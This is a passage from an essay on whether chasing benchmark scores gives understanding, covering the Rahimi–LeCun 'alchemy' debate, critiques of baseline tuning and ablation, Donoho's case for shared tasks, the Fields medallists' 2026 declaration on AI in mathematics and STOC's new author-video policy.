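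Yet leading models in the same season still failed some of the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, mostly by misreading images. These errors are more like poor eyesight than a failure to understand counting, but they do show that models can have one ability and lack another that would accompany it in a person. Anyone who could make progress on the Navier–Stokes problem could count the coffee mugs in a picture, but a model's success at the harder task is not good evidence that it can do the easier one.

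Sceptics should therefore give up the general claim that models only retrieve or imitate what they have seen, and stop treating a failure on a reworded problem as proof that a model lacks an ability. They also need human scores on the same problems for comparison. Those who credit models with understanding should accept that an exam result doesn't imply the same things about a model as about a person. They can reasonably say that a model understands a certain kind of mathematics, but they need separate evidence that it understands medicine or what a customer wants.

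### A test that would separate the two views

The two views lead to different predictions about a concept invented for the test, which no training text could have covered. The model would read a definition of the concept and then judge whether each of 1,000 examples fits it. The concept would resemble a familiar one, but the familiar concept would give the right answer on only half of the examples.

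A model that understood the definition but sometimes slipped might get 5% wrong in each half, while one that relied on resemblance might get 1% wrong in the first half and 9% in the second. Both would score 95% overall. With 500 examples in each half, the standard error of the gap between the halves is about 1.4 points, so an 8-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance. People would have to judge the same examples to check whether the second half was harder for them too. Repeated runs would show whether the model's errors were random or consistent.

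Testing whether a model grasps meaning would require a different experiment, which the octopus story suggests. Researchers could train one model only on text and another on text, images and physical interaction, then have each guide a person through building an unfamiliar device from ordinary objects. If Bender and Koller are right, the text-only model should eventually fall behind, and more text would not close the gap. Developers would have to train the text-only model specially, since many leading models already learn from images.

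## Whether pursuing scores gives researchers understanding

Researchers can also raise a score without knowing how they did it. Scientific understanding of a method means knowing why it works and when it will fail. For example, the pneumothorax detector's overall score did not show that it performed worse on untreated patients, but anyone who knew about the chest drains could have predicted this.

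### The alchemy debate

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht, who later led the rebuilding of the ImageNet test set, won the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made useful discoveries by trial and error but couldn't explain them.

One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works very well, but Rahimi said nobody understood why. A few days later, Rahimi and Recht (2017) complained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that experimental work had come to mean "beating benchmarks". They wanted controlled experiments that isolate the cause of an effect, as physicists' experiments do.

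They also described how a score can mislead researchers about causes. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Developers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, or a variant of it, trains it well. If someone then invents a faster training procedure, it may reach a lower training error and still do worse on the test, because developers chose the designs to suit the old procedure. The test scores would make the new procedure look worse in general, when it may only be worse for those designs.

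In one of the speech's examples, training broke down after a change in how the software rounded numbers. Rahimi presented this as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague looked for the cause and found that the change had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht withdrew the example as a software bug, though finding the bug had taken the kind of investigation they were asking for.

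Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators and by then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison with alchemy was insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before optics and steam engines before thermodynamics, because theorists rarely study anything complicated until it matters in practice. LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would converge, even though the networks often worked very well. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

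LeCun's history is a good argument against demanding a theory before using a method, but not against the request for better experiments, since a controlled experiment needs no theory. LeCun also agreed that the field needed to understand its methods better. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the situation to cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. The disagreement is over how much understanding researchers get from the routine work of raising scores.

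### Gains with the wrong explanation

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) give examples in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* of papers, including their own, that presented speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation said it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning roughly that the inputs to each layer change less while the network trains. The paper never specified how to measure this change. Other researchers had already begun to repeat the explanation as well known when later work suggested that it may be wrong. The scores were no reason to doubt the explanation, because batch normalisation did raise them.

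Researchers can also credit a gain to the wrong part of their work. In the mid-2010s, a series of new network designs set records on tests of predicting text. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared several with the LSTM, a standard design from 1997. They used a program to tune both the old and new designs' hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The well-tuned LSTMs beat the newer designs and set new records on two standard collections of text. Lipton and Steinhardt report similar problems in research on game-playing agents and image generators.

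Uneven tuning can make one of two equally good designs look better. If changing the settings of either design moves its true accuracy up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a team tries 100 settings for its own design and 5 for the old one, the best settings will be about 2.5 points above average for the new design and 1.2 points for the old one. The new design will then appear to be 1.3 points better. This lead would persist on a fresh test set because the chosen settings really are better, whereas a lead due to lucky test items would disappear. Evidence that rankings replicate is therefore not evidence that researchers have explained them correctly.

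In *Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 position paper, Sculley, Rahimi and two colleagues argued that experimental rigour had not kept up with the pace of results, and that this had sometimes slowed progress. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 review that found a similar problem in information retrieval, the study of search engines, where researchers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines. If ten papers each beat the same baseline by 2 points, the field may have improved by only 2 points in total.

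The usual remedy is an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. But removing one part at a time can mislead. If two changes together produce a 3-point gain, and either would produce the same gain alone, removing only one doesn't lower the score, so both look useless. Testing every combination avoids this, but ten changes would take 1,024 training runs. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that ablations are sometimes impractical and are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. They also recommend analysing errors and checking whether a result still holds when the settings or data change.

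Some of the most informative studies they describe propose no new method. One examined a reading test based on news articles and found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, while only 2% required several sentences. A researcher trying to top the leaderboard would have had little reason to find this out.

### The case for competitive testing

The statistician David Donoho sees the routine of raising scores as a scientific advance in itself. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) describes "frictionless reproducibility", which arises when researchers share data and easily rerun code, and compete on the same challenge. A newcomer can then rerun the best existing system, change something and quickly find out whether it helped. In the Netflix Challenge, a contest to predict how people would rate films, competitors had the same data but generally couldn't access one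 another's code, so they couldn't build on it directly.

Researchers in other fields have much more trouble building on each other's work. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication effort in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses reproduced. An explanation is of limited use to other psychologists if they can't repeat the calculation it came from. Shared code lets a field accumulate methods that work before anyone can explain them.

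Donoho's boldest claim, from a 2017 paper quoted in *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), is that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those where researchers have used shared tasks systematically. One reason, Campolo suggests, is that a ranking allows people who disagree about theory to agree on which system did better, and to keep working. Artificial intelligence has a long history of bitter disputes, such as the one between supporters of neural networks and supporters of hand-written symbolic rules.

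Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the standard objections to pursuing benchmark scores, many of which he has studied himself. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He has also tried to explain why they drove progress anyway.

The return of neural networks is the best example for this side. If LeCun's account is right, a preference for methods with proofs kept researchers away from neural networks for a decade, until the 2012 ImageNet competition made neural networks impossible to ignore. The winning paper combined several techniques without ablations, and some of those techniques later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the result was so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations was probably not worthwhile.

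They don't accept this as a general excuse. Many of the papers that made deep learning possible were careful experiments, such as studies of how to search for good settings or how different activation functions (the rules that determine a unit's output) behave. Most papers are also less significant than the ImageNet paper, and a few extra days of experiments would often be enough to show where a gain came from. There is also a limit to what a ranking can show. Campolo notes that results on a benchmark cannot explain why researchers chose that benchmark, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides a method's quality can determine whether it appears better.

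### What would count as evidence

Donoho's observation is a correlation. Shared tasks are easiest to set up for problems whose answers are easy to mark, and machine learning may also do best on those problems. People also often judge a field's success by its scores on the shared tasks, which makes the argument partly circular. A better comparison would look at fields that adopted shared tasks at different times, and measure something nobody was competing on, such as how often a speech recogniser's customers have to repeat themselves.

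The critics' examples show that false explanations occur but not how common they are, because Lipton and Steinhardt chose them deliberately and favoured established researchers to avoid singling out students. Someone could estimate the frequency by taking 100 random papers that report a gain, tuning the old methods as much as the new ones, and counting how many gains remain.

Neither study would measure understanding directly. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions. That question could become an experiment in which researchers hear about 50 untried changes to a system, half of which help, and predict which ones do. Someone guessing would have only about a 3% chance of getting 32 or more right. If people who know the field's explanations do no better than people who have only seen the leaderboard, the explanations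 add little.

Researchers have gained some predictive knowledge from scores. By measuring systems repeatedly, they found "scaling laws", which predict a model's average performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. But this is only half of what understanding requires, because a formula for the average doesn't explain why a model works or identify the cases on which it will fail.

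### The Fields medallists' declaration

A similar argument arose in mathematics in September 2026, when 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration about a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but objects to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

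The medallists argue that the purpose of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for it. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would discuss and simplify the proof, sometimes for decades, until it was fit for a textbook. Now companies often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. The medallists fear that a flood of such results could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by working on problems.

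This is another example of Goodhart's law. Solving a hard problem was good evidence of understanding because people could rarely solve one without it, but that may not be true of a machine. The argument is plausible, but the declaration contains no measurements of the harm. Such results had been appearing for only a few months, so there could hardly have been any.

By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatories. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by subtracting each cube from the next. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but he found that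 taking differences of nth powers n times always gives the constant n!, and he understood the topic much better when he later met it in class.

However, Gowers rejects the idea that understanding is the only right aim. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and he thinks mathematics has benefited from having both.

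Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen compares AI to satellite navigation, which made an old and difficult skill unnecessary without anyone mourning it. This is convincing for people who only want to use a theorem, but less so about where the next ideas will come from, which is what worries the medallists.

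M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by their publications, so it is odd to blame machines for being good at producing them. Similarly, machine learning conferences have arguably long judged research by benchmark records.

People can also come to understand a result after a machine proves it. In October 2026, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, describes how the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who first posed the conjecture. By the end of the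 month she was giving a talk on the proof. But few results will get this much attention from people who have prepared for so long.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand their papers. The 2027 programme committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the results, the main ideas of the proof and why the problem matters. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose substantial use.

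STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute video with a human author visible on screen. The video can't supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may now reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever its technical merits.

The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list shows 1,665. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, or 7 hours for each of the committee's 99 members, so the plan is feasible. But a recorded talk is only a proxy for understanding, and authors can rehearse it with help from AI. One of the committee's main worries is speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own papers, and viewers can't ask questions during a recording. A short live interview would be a better test, though it would take more organising.

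Machine learning arguably needs such a rule more than mathematics does. Once people have checked a proof, whatever produced it, they can rely on the theorem in every case it covers, including the worst, even if they don't understand the argument and so miss its ideas. A benchmark gain may not carry over to other cases, and people who don't know what caused it will find it hard to predict where it will hold.

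The rule would be harder to apply in machine learning. By STOC's count, the machine learning conference ICLR has 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before, and their videos would total about 25,000 hours. Authors would also have to explain how they tuned the models they compared, because a clear account of how a new network design works would not have exposed the problem that Melis and colleagues found. Reviewers would have had to ask how much time went into tuning the LSTM.
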